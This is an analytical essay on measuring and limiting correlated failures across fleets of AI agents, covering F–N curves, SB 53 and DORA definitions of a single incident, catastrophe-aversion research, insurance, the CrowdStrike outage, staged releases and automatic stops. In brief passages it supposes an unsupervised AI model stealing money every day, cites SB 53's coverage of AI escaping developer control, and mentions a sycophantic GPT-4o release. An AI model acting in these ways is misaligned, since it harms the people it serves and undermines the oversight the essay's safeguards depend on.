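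Courts have traditionally looked at whether losses were close together in time and place to decide whether they count as one. Trout and colleagues observe that these tests work poorly for digital failures. The same prompt can harm customers on different continents within a second, and two customers of one shop can suffer from unrelated errors on the same morning. They suggest that insurers specify in the policy what makes losses count as one, for example by stating whether losses from similar false statements do so if a single bad dataset caused them all.

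Their suggestion would also suit an F–N curve, because it fixes the boundary before anyone knows which answer is convenient. But an analyst shouldn't simply copy an insurer's clause, because an insurer may define an event narrowly or broadly to control what it pays, whereas a safety regulator wants to know how many people one defect can harm. Applying a clause also requires evidence of what caused the loss. Trout and colleagues say that without proper logs, it is often impossible to tell whether a loss came from the underlying model or from the customer's own configuration.

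### How the law draws the line

HSE defines a single industrial activity by the source of the risk. The definition determines which tanks belong on one curve but not which deaths belong to one event, a question that rarely arises for a chemical plant. HSE applies two tests to a plant, company control and location, and only company control still makes sense for software. A vendor's fleet is more like a cross-country pipeline, since a single operator runs it and its customers may be anywhere.

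California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires that the deaths, injuries or damage arise from "a single incident", which the law does not define. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft set the threshold at 100 victims, which the final law lowered to 50. The law also requires yearly recommendations on whether to update three definitions, including "frontier model", but "single incident" is not among them.

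The omission could matter if, for example, an AI model with no meaningful human oversight stole $15 million a day for 100 days by the same trick. The $1.5 billion total would exceed the threshold if the thefts counted as one incident, but each day's theft would fall far below it if counted separately. The way thefts are counted matters less for the law's requirement to report actual incidents, because a developer must also report a loss of control that injures even one person.

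Most of the failures discussed so far would fall outside SB 53 wherever the boundary of a single failure is drawn. The law covers only three kinds of conduct: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattacks or acts that would be serious crimes if a human committed them, and escape from the control of the developer or user. An agent that wrongly refused refunds would probably not qualify, however many customers it affected. The law gives a number of victims but refers only to a "foreseeable and material risk" rather than a frequency, so it does not define a point on an F–N plot.

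DORA comes closest to grouping by cause. Under the European Commission's rules, smaller incidents count as one major incident if they have the same apparent root cause, have occurred at least twice within six months, and together meet the criteria for a major incident. Firms must check for such patterns every month, although the smallest firms are exempt.

Suppose the prompt fault occurs at a bank with 10,000 clients and counts as a technology incident under DORA. The client threshold for a major incident is more than 10% of clients or more than 100,000. The fault affects 50 clients a day, or 0.5%, but the running total passes 10% on the 21st day. To be major, the incident must also affect a critical service and meet at least one other threshold, such as lasting more than 24 hours. If it does, the fault is one major incident with 5,000 affected clients after 100 days, even though each day's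 failures look minor on their own.

The 10% rule suits the supervision of individual firms but not an F–N curve. An incident that affects 11 of a firm's 100 clients is over the threshold, while one that affects 99,999 of a firm's million clients is not. The regulation also sets a threshold of 100,000 clients to catch large incidents at large firms, but an F–N curve would need the actual number of victims in every case.

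A parallel EU regulation, reproduced by Springlex (2024), also combines incidents with the same apparent root cause that have occurred at least twice within six months. It adds up only their financial losses, whereas DORA also counts clients, so the two regulations define an event the same way but measure its harm differently. Some of these rules may change. The DORA rules were in force in April 2026, but in October the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states had agreed a negotiating position on simpler cyber reporting rules. That position has no legal effect yet.

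### Whose curve it is

Under DORA, each firm groups its own incidents, and no firm can see what happens to another's clients. Suppose Fleet B's 10,000 customers belong to 100 firms with 100 customers each, and every firm uses the same vendor's agent. The shared fault occurs 0.1825 times a year and causes a failure for every customer. The table leaves out the scattered errors.

| Who draws the curve | Events per year | Victims per event | Victims per year |
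|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 0.1825 | 100 | 18.25 |
| Someone who adds up the 100 firms' curves | 18.25 | 100 | 1,825 |
| The vendor | 0.1825 | 10,000 | 1,825 |

No firm sees more than 100 victims. Each has a failure that size about once every five and a half years, and might reasonably decide that this is acceptable. Adding up the firms' curves gives the right number of victims per year but hides the large event, because it turns one failure affecting 10,000 customers into 100 failures affecting 100 each. Evans and Verlander's objection to combining systems concerned separate accidents, but these firms share one. To draw the correct curve, somebody has to know that the 100 failures had one cause.

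European financial supervisors already face a version of this problem. The European Supervisory Authorities' *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT related incidents* (2026) is their first under DORA. Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* gives the total as 3,383 major incidents, about 29% of which began with a failure at an outside provider. But this total counts incidents as individual firms reported them. In February 2025, a rare hardware fault in a storage system stopped TARGET Services, which settle payments and securities across Europe, for several hours. European Pensions' *Pensions sector among least affected by major ICT incidents in 2025* reports that some communities received salaries and pensions late.

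That single fault produced many reports, as did the power cut in Spain and Portugal in April. According to nocash.ro, the supervisors say such events caused the spikes in the monthly figures. An analyst who treated the 3,383 reports as separate events would overstate the number of small failures and miss the large ones. Outsiders can't easily correct this error, because the European Supervisory Authorities publish the data anonymised and aggregated.

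The vendor is the obvious candidate to draw the larger curve, because it can see which version of the prompt, model and tools handled each case and which firms were using that version. But it may not know who was harmed. An agent's log shows that it refused a refund, while the firm's records show whether the customer was entitled to one. The vendor would have to ask all 100 firms, some of which might be considering legal action against it. It also has an interest in reporting a hundred small events rather than one large one.

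A model provider could in principle draw an F–N curve that extends to even larger failures. If 20 vendors of this size used one provider's model, a defect in it could reach 200,000 customers. But the provider knows even less about the harm, since it may see only a request and an answer, without knowing which person the case concerned.

An insurer that covers many of the firms could match their claims, but only for losses its policies cover. Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses from failures in an upstream provider's model, because one such failure could affect too many policyholders at once. This is prudent for the insurers, but their claims records would then omit some of the largest events. Trout and colleagues also want reinsurers, which insure the insurers, to require reports on AI exposure. Those reports would show how many firms depend on the same supplier,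 but not how often that supplier fails.

A regulator could require the missing information from both sides. Each record would need the agent's version, the dates of the failure, the number of people whose harm exceeded the minimum, and a reference number for the root cause that all firms share. The regulator would also need to recognise customers who appear in several firms' records. To calculate F rather than only count events, it would need to know how many fleets had been running and for how long.

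Some regulators already have part of this. According to Finance Magnates' *EU Regulators Advance Third-Party ICT Oversight Under DORA and Reiterate Crypto Warnings*, EU supervisors designated 19 outside technology providers as critical in 2025, which allows them to examine a supplier as well as its customers. That power covers suppliers to financial firms, but not a vendor whose agents serve shops and airlines. The EU's AI Act requires some companies outside finance to report severe incidents, but Trout and colleagues expect that much of the data will be available only to the authorities. For now, a vendor with many customers may be the only party able to draw the curve for its own fleet, and its customers would have to rely on what it tells them.

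## Whether one large failure is worse than the same harm spread out

A vendor with an accurate curve for its own fleet still has to decide how to judge it. Fleet A and Fleet B have almost the same expected harm, so someone who cares only about expected harm will be nearly indifferent between them. Someone who prefers Fleet A because its failures never come all at once is catastrophe averse. Using a criterion line steeper than −1 makes that preference a rule but doesn't justify the preference.

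Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, call one risk more catastrophic than another if both have the same expected number of deaths but the first is more likely to cause either very few deaths or very many. Catastrophe aversion is a preference for the less catastrophic risk, and catastrophe acceptance is the opposite. Fleet B is more catastrophic than Fleet A by this definition, if we ignore the one wrong case a year by which their averages differ. The definition holds expected harm fixed because nobody disputes that a failure affecting 10,000 customers is worse than one affecting ten.

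The case for aversion to large accidents combines three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that harm to many people at once is worse in itself. The second is that the public sees it that way and regulators should follow. The third is that large accidents cause further harm, which a count of direct victims leaves out.

### Whether size matters in itself

Rheinberger and Treich take an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who imagines three environmental problems. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third is certain to kill 200. The expected number of deaths is 200 in each case. Sunstein would give priority to the first problem because he thinks losing 200 million people, about two thirds of the US population, is far more than a million times as bad as losing 200.

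The example doesn't isolate size, though many people will agree with him. A country that lost two thirds of its people would also lose most of its doctors, farmers and power engineers, and many survivors would die as a result. A planner who counted those later deaths could rank the first problem highest without giving size any extra weight.

The US President and Vice President don't fly together. If each flight had a 1% chance of crashing, flying together would give a 1% chance that both die. Flying separately would give a 1.98% chance that exactly one dies and a 0.01% chance that both do. The expected number of deaths is 0.02 either way, but the country needs at least one of them to survive.

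The economist Thomas Schelling reached the opposite conclusion about a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. If they split up, exactly one of them will die. If they fly together, there is a 25% chance that all four die and a 75% chance that none does. Either way, each person has a 25% chance of dying. Schelling thought they should fly together, because if they died, hardly anyone would be left to grieve.

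Both judgements seem right, and both depend on how the deaths would affect the people left behind. A formula based only on the number of deaths would have to treat the deaths of two leaders the same as the deaths of two relatives.

Such a formula also makes the value of helping one person depend on how many others are harmed. If an accident with n victims has a disutility of n², sparing one of 100 victims reduces the total by 100² − 99² = 199, while sparing someone who would have been the only victim reduces it by 1, even though the person spared gains the same in both cases. Rheinberger and Treich call this property non-separability and report that many scholars find it objectionable.

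They add that rules of this kind violate the Pareto principle, that one option is better than another if everyone affected would be better off with it. The effect can be extreme in a large fleet. If each event counts as n^α, Fleet B's average daily total is about 5 + 0.0005 × 10,000^α. The table shows how often a fleet with only independent errors could fail and still be judged no worse than Fleet B.

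| α | Fleet B's weighted harm per day | Independent error rate judged equally bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 1.1 | 18 | 0.18% |
| 1.2 | 37 | 0.37% |
| 1.5 | 505 | 5% |
| 2 | 50,005 | none, since even 100% gives only 10,000 |

With α = 1.5, a regulator would be indifferent between Fleet B and a fleet that made fifty times as many errors. With α = 2, it would prefer a fleet that got every case wrong every day, for 10,000 unrelated reasons, to Fleet B, which fails everybody once in five and a half years. Every customer would choose Fleet B. An exponent of 1.1 or 1.2 avoids this absurd result, but the claim that size is bad in itself gives no reason to choose one figure over the other.

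### Keeney's conflict with equality

Catastrophe aversion can also conflict with fairness, as the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980. Rheinberger and Treich illustrate the conflict with a coin toss and two people, called Ann and Ben below.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Ann's risk | Ben's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | both live | both die | 50% | 50% |
| Opposite fates | only Ben dies | only Ann dies | 50% | 50% |
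| Fixed victim | only Ben dies | only Ben dies | 0% | 100% |

Every row has one expected death. Someone averse to catastrophes prefers opposite fates to a shared fate, because under opposite fates the two people never die together. But someone who wants equal outcomes prefers a shared fate, because neither person ends up worse off than the other. A catastrophe-averse person is also indifferent between opposite fates and a fixed victim, since exactly one person dies in both, although fixing the victim is plainly unfair to Ben.

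Keeney's own result concerned equal chances rather than equal outcomes, and he assumed that individual risks were independent. If Ann and Ben each have an independent 50% risk of dying, there is a 25% chance that both die and a 25% chance that neither does. If Ben's risk rises to 100% and Ann's falls to zero, exactly one person dies. Equal chances therefore produce a wider spread of outcomes, so a catastrophe-averse planner would have to prefer sacrificing Ben.

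The independence assumption rules out most real catastrophes. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018) extend the result to dependent risks and derive conditions under which more equality and more correlation make a situation more catastrophic.

Within each fleet, every customer has the same chance of a wrong result. A vendor could therefore make Fleet B's failures less correlated without shifting risk between customers, and the conflict over equal chances wouldn't arise. It would return if the vendor always tried new versions on the same small group of customers, who would then bear more than their share of the risk. The vendor could avoid this by choosing the group at random each time.

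The conflict over equal outcomes remains, but it gives little reason to prefer Fleet B. When the shared fault occurs, all 10,000 customers get the same bad result, whereas Fleet A harms about ten people a day. But if Ann is going to die anyway, Ben's death does not help her. Similarly, a customer who has lost a refund does not get it back because 9,999 others have lost theirs. Schelling's family had a better reason to share a fate, because a survivor would have suffered from the others' deaths.

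### What people choose in experiments

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the public seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare severe ones, even if the small ones did more harm in total. This supposed attitude is the usual reason for a steep criterion line, and researchers have since tested it by asking people to choose between risks to other people's lives.

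Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, drew on several such studies. In one, as Rheinberger and Treich describe it, several hundred students chose whether to reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, although reducing the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%.

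Abrahamsson and Johansson (2006), in *Risk Preferences Regarding Multiple Fatalities*, studied 87 people in Sweden with professional or educational knowledge of risk and crisis management. They used a trade-off method, in which a participant adjusts one death toll until two gambles seem equally bad. Each answer is used in the next question, which produces a series of death tolls separated by equal steps in badness. If someone's series ran 0, 100, 250, 500, each further death would count for less than the one before. Over the range of 0 to 1,000 deaths, most participants' answers followed this pattern, which means they were catastrophe accepting.

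In *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, Rheinberger (2010) gave lay people and hazard experts two tasks involving 1 to 100 possible deaths, and neither group showed extra aversion to deaths that occur together. One task asked them to choose between road safety options that differed in the frequency of accidents and the number of deaths. Their answers implied an exponent of 0.84 on the number of deaths, so an accident with 100 deaths counts for about as much as 48 separate deaths. Asked about their choices, participants said that planners should answer for repeated small accidents, but they attributed rare large ones to chance. That reasoning would hardly apply to a failure caused by a vendor's own edit to a prompt.

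Londoners gave similar answers about the Underground. Rheinberger and Treich report a 1995 survey by Jones-Lee and Loomes, in which only 20% of 222 people agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. About 67% thought the separate accidents were worse.

Of the 19 results in Rheinberger and Treich's table, 13 show catastrophe acceptance, 3 show aversion and 3 are mixed. They conclude that there is more evidence against aversion than for it, but call the findings "somewhat blurry". The choices were hypothetical, few participants had ever needed to think like a government planner, and the questions usually left out the cost of each option.

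Some of the 13 results are probably weak evidence about large accidents. In a study by Keller and Sarin, 100 islanders needed a serum that was in short supply. Participants could give everyone a small dose, which left each person with a 10% risk of death, or give it all to the 50 northerners, which left them with a 5% risk and the 50 southerners with 15%. Either way, ten people were expected to die. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses, which counts as catastrophe acceptance because equal risks make the death toll more variable. But the variance was 9 with equal doses and 8.75 with the other option, a difference participants could hardly have noticed. Their judgments of which option was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly.

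Other results in the table may reflect a failure to grasp large numbers. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found that people cared less about saving a given number of lives as the number at risk grew, an effect they called "psychophysical numbing". If people find it hard to imagine 10,000 deaths, their answers are a poor guide to how bad those deaths would be.

The evidence for aversion has weaknesses too. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk*, asked whether it was better to lose one unidentified person out of 100 for certain or to expose each of the 100 to an independent 1 in 100 risk of death. According to Rheinberger and Treich, 100 of the 118 participants accepted the certain death. But the gamble poses little risk of catastrophe, since it has only a 2% chance of killing more than three people. When Keller and Sarin repeated the study, 42 of 53 participants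 chose the gamble. Another result supporting aversion comes from 22 senior French officials, whose responsibility for local safety may have influenced their answers.

The remaining result, from Itaoka and colleagues' study, concerned accidents at nuclear power plants. Rheinberger and Treich suggest that feelings about the hazard explain why people were averse to these accidents but not to road accidents. Nuclear accidents are rare, frightening and outside an individual's control. If so, the premise that the public dislikes large accidents may be true of only some hazards, and a single exponent for all of them would be wrong.

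Wording also affects which option people choose. Tversky and Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people and offered two programmes. One would save exactly 200, while the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option, but when the same outcomes were described as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. When Druckman later described both the deaths and the lives saved, 43% chose the certain option.

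Yeo, in *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, objects that most of these experiments record what people prefer rather than what they think is right. In his newer study, one group imagined a ship's captain who could save 45 of 50 stranded people for certain or take a 90% chance of saving all 50 and a 10% chance of saving nobody. In another version, the captain could save five for certain or take a 10% chance of saving all 50. A second group considered a similar choice about a release of toxic gas. Participants said whether one option was morally required or either was permissible.

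Requiring the certain option was the least popular answer in both groups, but the differences between the three answers were not statistically significant (p = 0.065 for the rescue and 0.081 for the gas). Yeo recruited 400 people online but excluded about half for failing an attention check, leaving 201. The study therefore shows that people disagree, and gives only weak evidence that aversion is a minority view.

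These experiments all concern deaths, but others have tested correlated losses of money. Rheinberger and Treich cite a study by Friedl and colleagues, who found that people would pay significantly more to insure against a loss that struck them independently than against one that also struck others at the same time. A customer may therefore mind losing a refund less if everyone else has lost one too. However, other experiments with money have had inconsistent results, and a customer of an AI agent usually can't see what happened to other customers.

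This evidence gives little support to regulators who want to justify a steep line by public opinion. Large accidents could still be worse than the same total harm spread out, since people can be wrong about ethics as well as about probabilities, but that view would need an argument that doesn't rest on public opinion.

### Further harm from large accidents

A more promising argument is that large accidents do damage beyond their direct victims. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and this led to additional road deaths that are not included in the attacks' death toll.

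Slovic and colleagues accept that accidents can have such consequences but deny that these consequences depend mainly on the death toll. They describe accidents as signals, so one that harms few people can have immense consequences if it convinces the public that more and worse accidents are coming. They therefore recommend replacing formulas based only on the number of deaths with detailed models of the likely consequences. By their reasoning, an agent that shows a single medical record to a stranger could do more damage than one that sends 10,000 late replies, if the leak reveals that every record is exposed.

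Alarm of this kind can be perfectly rational. Suppose customers are 95% sure that a vendor's shared fault occurs on one day in 2,000, and think there is a 5% chance that it occurs on one day in 50. If the fault occurs on the first day, the probability of the higher rate rises to

(0.05 × 0.02) / (0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.0005) ≈ 68%.

Customers should now expect about five complete failures in the coming year, up from about half of one. They would have learned almost nothing from a single scattered error. If they leave for a safer vendor, the first vendor loses business, but the customers avoid further harm. Lost trust increases the total harm only if it leads people to switch to something more dangerous, as it did when Americans drove instead of flying, or to stop using a service that was safe.

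In its guidance for inspectors of chemical sites, HSE distinguishes societal risk from societal concern, which also includes public outcry, political reaction and loss of confidence in the regulator. HSE says these may be harder to express in numbers.

In the same guidance, HSE explained that it preferred to use expected deaths because recent research, which it didn't identify, had questioned "explicit mathematic scale aversion". Its screening tools still calculated an index that gave large accidents extra weight. HSE later withdrew the guidance, so it isn't evidence of HSE's current policy, but it does show how one experienced regulator's thinking developed.

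HSE still expected operators to spend more than the strict value of the lives saved. The larger the overall risk, the higher the suggested multiple, perhaps up to ten. At HSE's 2008 value of £1.65 million per death prevented, a measure expected to save 0.2 lives over its lifetime was worth £330,000, but an operator whose risk was near the limit might have had to spend up to £3.3 million on it. Inspectors could ask for a higher multiple near a hospital, because patients are hard to evacuate. This applies Slovic and colleagues' advice in a modest way, by giving weight to a specific difficulty rather than to the number of deaths.

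Rheinberger and Treich point out that a company may not have enough capital to compensate the victims of a large accident, and that limited liability then weakens its incentive to prevent one.

Suppose each wrong result costs a customer $100 and the vendor can pay out at most $500,000 at any one time. Fleet A's errors cost customers about $1,000 a day, which the vendor pays from its revenue. Fleet B's shared fault costs customers $1 million in a day, and the vendor can pay only half of that. Because the fault occurs 0.18 times a year, about $91,000 a year goes uncompensated on average, a quarter of all the harm Fleet B does. A safeguard that eliminated the fault for $120,000 a year would benefit society, because it would prevent $182,500 of expected harm a year. The vendor wouldn't buy it, because its expected payments would fall by only $91,000.

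This is a good reason to treat Fleet B as worse than Fleet A, but it doesn't support an exponent. Below 5,000 victims, the vendor can pay everyone, so the number of victims doesn't affect the unpaid loss. Above that, each further victim adds $100 of unpaid loss. A richer vendor with the same fleet would have a higher threshold.

### Harms that can be repaired

Unlike deaths, most errors by a customer service agent can be reversed. For example, a vendor can pay a wrongly refused refund a week late. The harm from such an error therefore depends partly on how quickly someone corrects it, and a large failure can overwhelm the people who correct errors.

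Suppose the vendor's staff can correct 50 cases a day. Fleet A gives them about ten a day, which they finish the same day. Fleet B's shared fault gives them 10,000 at once, and new errors take up five of their 50 daily corrections, leaving 45 for the backlog. Clearing it takes 10,000/45 ≈ 222 days, so the average customer waits about 111 days. Over the long run, Fleet B's customers wait a total of roughly 200,000 days a year for errors from the shared fault to be corrected, compared with 3,650 for Fleet A's customers if each correction takes one day.

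The two fleets make the same number of errors, but Fleet B causes more than fifty times as much delay. An analyst can see this difference by counting days of delay as well as errors, without deciding whether harming many people at once is worse in itself.

But this calculation assumes that staff correct each case by hand. If one bad line in the prompt made the agent refuse every refund, an engineer could remove the line and run all 10,000 cases again in an afternoon. Fleet A's errors have thousands of different causes, so no single change would fix them. The shared cause that makes cases fail together may also make them easier to correct.

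Whether it does depends on the action. The vendor can reverse a refusal but can't retrieve leaked records, and it can restore a deleted database only if somebody kept a copy that the agent couldn't access. Some errors become permanent if they aren't fixed in time, such as a missed deadline for an insurance claim or a visa. For those, 222 days is far too long. A company that has replaced its human staff with the agent also can't easily call them back for one bad day.

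The argument from further harm therefore applies to agents, but less uniformly than to explosions. An analyst would need to know how many cases the vendor could repair at once, how long customers can wait, and which actions nobody can undo. Depending on these factors, a failure with 500 victims could be worse than one with 10,000.

### Why insurers avoid correlated losses

Insurers have reason to dislike large correlated losses because they have to remain solvent. The broker Aon has contrasted a single loss of $400 million, which insurers could absorb, with 10,000 losses at once, which they couldn't. This comparison doesn't hold total harm fixed, since 10,000 losses could add up to far more than $400 million. But correlation would be a problem for an insurer even if the totals were equal.

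Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies that use AI agents, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing $40,000. Expected claims are $400,000 a year, or $40 per policy. If the losses are independent, the insurer will receive about ten claims in a typical year and almost never more than thirty, so $1.2 million would cover the claims in nearly any year.

Now suppose that all the losses come from a defect in one provider's model, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of hitting every company at once. Expected claims are still $400,000 a year, but the insurer needs $400 million available to be sure of paying. If investors want an extra 5% a year for setting that money aside, customers would have to pay another $20 million a year, or $2,000 per policy, on top of the $40 per policy in expected claims.

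Few would, but an insurer can limit its exposure in other ways. It can exclude losses from a provider's model, as Trout and colleagues recommend for now, or set a low limit on each policy. Neither reduces the total loss. With a limit of $2,000, the insurer in this example could lose at most $20 million, but the 10,000 companies would still lose $400 million between them and bear $380 million of it themselves.

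An insurer's aversion to correlated losses is therefore evidence that guaranteeing compensation for them is expensive, which is a real cost whoever bears it. It isn't evidence that victims suffer more when they suffer together. If the insurer sold the policies without enough capital and went bankrupt, people with unrelated claims, such as for a house fire, could also go unpaid. An analyst could count them directly as additional victims of the same defect.

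Exclusions also reduce safety. Rheinberger and Treich note that governments may require companies to buy insurance because insurers monitor their customers and encourage them to reduce losses. If insurers exclude the failures that vendors are least able to pay for, nobody with money at stake will check the precautions against those failures.

### When a shared failure is easier to put right

A simultaneous failure is also easier to notice, which helps its victims. A customer who is wrongly refused often can't tell that the refusal was wrong. Suppose one in ten victims complains, and 200 customers a day complain about correct decisions. Fleet A's errors add one complaint a day, which nobody would notice among the 200, while Fleet B's shared fault adds 1,000, and staff will start looking for a cause that morning.

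Once the fault is found, the vendor can use its logs to identify every case the faulty version handled and compensate all 10,000 customers, including the 9,000 who didn't complain. In Fleet A it compensates only customers who complain, so about 3,285 of the 3,650 victims each year get nothing. In Fleet B about 1,640 victims of scattered errors get nothing, about half as many. On these assumptions, someone who cares about uncompensated harm should prefer Fleet B, even though its failures are larger.

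Victims of a shared failure can also sue more easily. Few people would sue over a $50 refund, and each of Fleet A's victims would have to show what went wrong in their own case. Ten thousand people harmed by the same line in a prompt could rely on the same evidence and share the cost of a lawyer.

These advantages require a vendor that can afford to pay and chooses to look for victims who haven't complained, and a failure large enough to notice. If a fault makes an extra 3% of cases fail, as in the earlier example, it adds 300 errors and about 30 complaints a day. The usual 200 complaints vary by about 14 from day to day, so 230 could be mistaken for normal variation. Someone who compared weekly totals would probably notice the increase, but by then more than 2,000 customers would have received a wrong result, too many for the staff to correct quickly by hand.

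## How release, detection and diversity limit the size of a failure

A vendor can't prevent every shared fault, but it can limit how many customers a fault reaches before somebody stops the agent. The size of the failure is roughly

victims = cases per hour × share of customers exposed × share of their cases that fail × hours until the agent stops.

Fleet B handles 10,000 cases a day, or about 417 an hour. If every case fails and the vendor takes two hours to stop the agent, there are about 833 victims. If only 1% of customers have the faulty version, there are about 8 victims.

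The formula counts wrong results rather than victims. In Fleet B, where each customer has one case a day, the two numbers are equal only for the first 24 hours.

The last two factors tend to offset each other, since a fault that causes errors in only 3% of cases may run for days. In four days it produces 1,200 wrong results, more than a total failure produces in two hours.

### Staged release

The vendor has the most control over the share of customers exposed. In a staged release, it might give a new version to 1% of customers for a day, then to 10% for a day, and then to everyone. If the new version fails on every case, at most 100 customers get a wrong result on the first day.

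A stage that small often misses rarer faults. If a fault affects 1% of cases, the chance that it appears at least once in 100 cases is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The vendor also has to recognise the failure when it happens. The table shows the chance that staff recognise at least one failure.

| Share of cases the fault affects | 100 cases, staff recognise every failure | 100 cases, staff recognise one in ten | 1,000 cases, staff recognise one in ten |
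|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 10% |

Recognition matters as much as the number of cases, as OpenAI found when its first users liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

A fault may also affect nobody in the first group. If it affects only 50 of the 10,000 customers, because their accounts have an unusual setting, a first group of 1% chosen at random has about a 60% chance of including none of them.

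Longer release stages find more faults but delay repairs. Suppose an update fixes a fault that harms 300 customers a day. If the vendor gives it to 1% of customers on the first day, 10% by the second and everyone on the third, the old fault harms about 570 more customers than if everyone had received the update on the first day.

Some faults appear only after the last stage of a release, such as those triggered by a particular date, a rare request or an unannounced change by the model provider. By then every customer is exposed, and only stopping the agents quickly can limit the damage.

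### The CrowdStrike outage

The best-documented failure of this kind involved ordinary software. CrowdStrike's security product, Falcon, runs a small program called the sensor on each customer's computers. The company frequently sends the sensors new instructions about which threats to look for. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates crashed Windows computers around the world.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. This is an average of about 109,000 devices per minute. The number of people harmed could be quite different, since a letter from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2024) lists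 911 emergency call centres among the services affected.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the defect to a feature introduced in February, almost five months before the failure. The feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20. The tests used a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read the missing input. A stress test in March found nothing wrong, and four updates that used the feature in March and April worked as expected. The July update was the first to specify a real value for the 21st field. When sensors tried to compare that value with the missing input, they read past the end of the list and Windows crashed. The program that checked updates before release had passed this one because it was also written for 21 inputs.

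The clean record was therefore worthless as evidence about the 21st field. Another hundred updates with a wildcard there would have revealed nothing.

CrowdStrike already staged its releases, but only for the sensor's code. New code went to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. The defect passed through these stages because nothing had yet triggered it. The update that triggered it counted as configuration data, so CrowdStrike did not stage it and customers could not delay it.

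Sending that update to a small group of machines first would very probably have exposed the fault, because crashes are hard to miss. If it had gone to 1% of the machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed. A fleet of agents could have the same gap if the vendor stages new models but sends prompt edits or tool settings to everyone at once.

Withdrawing the update protected computers that hadn't yet received it but did not repair those that had. Computer Weekly reports that affected machines entered a boot loop, restarting before they had finished starting up. GeekWire describes the original remedy as starting a machine in safe mode and deleting the faulty file. The House committee cited reports that recovery could take days and millions of hours of manual work.

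CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) says that automated repair methods became available on 22 July. Compared with the week before, more than 97% of Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. These percentages include machines that never crashed, so recovery among the crashed machines was probably slower than they suggest. Limiting total harm therefore requires shortening the repair time as well as the 78 minutes that the faulty update was live.

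In *Testimony of Adam Meyers*, Meyers (2024) told Congress on CrowdStrike's behalf that the company now releases configuration updates gradually, to widening groups of customers called rings. It waits and collects data between rings, and can reverse the update if problems appear. Customers can also choose when and where to install updates. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), they can now lock their systems to a particular version of the configuration, and a sensor that detects repeated crashes automatically enters safe mode. These changes are sensible, but the company's account gives no figure for how many faults the rings have caught.

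### Pinned versions, rollback, limits and stops

Vendors of AI agents can use similar methods. Many model providers offer dated versions of a model, and a vendor can pin its agent to one so that the agent doesn't switch when a newer version appears. The vendor can then test the new version and release it in stages. Providers eventually retire old versions, so pinning only postpones the change.

Pinning also doesn't hold constant everything that affects the model's answers. The three faults at Anthropic in the summer of 2025 were in the systems that ran its models, so a customer who had pinned a version could still have received worse answers. A vendor can watch for such changes by running the same test cases every day, even when it has changed nothing itself.

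OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll GPT-4o back to an earlier version. In a fleet that handles 10,000 cases a day, that delay could add 10,000 wrong results after the vendor knew about the fault. A vendor that keeps the previous version running for some customers can switch the rest back much faster. It should restore the prompt, model and tools together, since an old prompt may refer to a tool that no longer exists.

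Spending limits work even if nobody recognises an error. Suppose Fleet B normally pays a $50 refund in one of every ten cases, or about $2,100 an hour, and a fault makes it pay $50 in every case. A limit of $50 per case would not help, because the fleet could still pay out $500,000 in a day. With a limit of $4,000 an hour for the whole fleet, payments would stop after 80 refunds, less than 12 minutes into the fault. They have to stay stopped until a person lifts the block, or the fleet will start paying again an hour later.

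A limit on actions works the same way, such as letting the fleet delete only 20 accounts an hour. Many agents already run for only a few steps before a human intervenes, but limiting each agent's steps doesn't limit how many agents make the same mistake at once.

Neither kind of limit would catch a fault that wrongly refuses refunds, because spending would fall. An automatic stop can respond to unusual behaviour in either direction. Suppose every case is a refund request, the agent properly refuses 20% of them, and software checks each block of 100 cases. If the software stops the fleet at 40 or more refusals, and the cases are independent, a false stop will happen only about once in eight years. A fault that makes the agent refuse every request will trigger the stop within 200 cases, which take less than half an hour.

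If the fault raises refusals only from 20% to 23%, the same check has about a 1% chance of catching it each day. A count over the whole day is much more sensitive. The fleet normally makes about 2,000 refusals a day, with a standard deviation of 40, so an extra 300 would stand out. A vendor could use a short count to stop large faults quickly and a daily count to find smaller ones. Even the daily count would miss a fault that makes agents refuse the wrong customers without changing the number of refusals.

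A vendor that uses an automatic stop also needs another way to handle the cases that keep arriving. If the vendor has no staff to take them and no earlier version to run, stopping the agent delays 10,000 cases a day, including those the agent would have handled correctly. That delay is worth accepting if the agent is deleting accounts, but perhaps not if it is making small mistakes in 3% of its replies.

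### Dividing customers among versions

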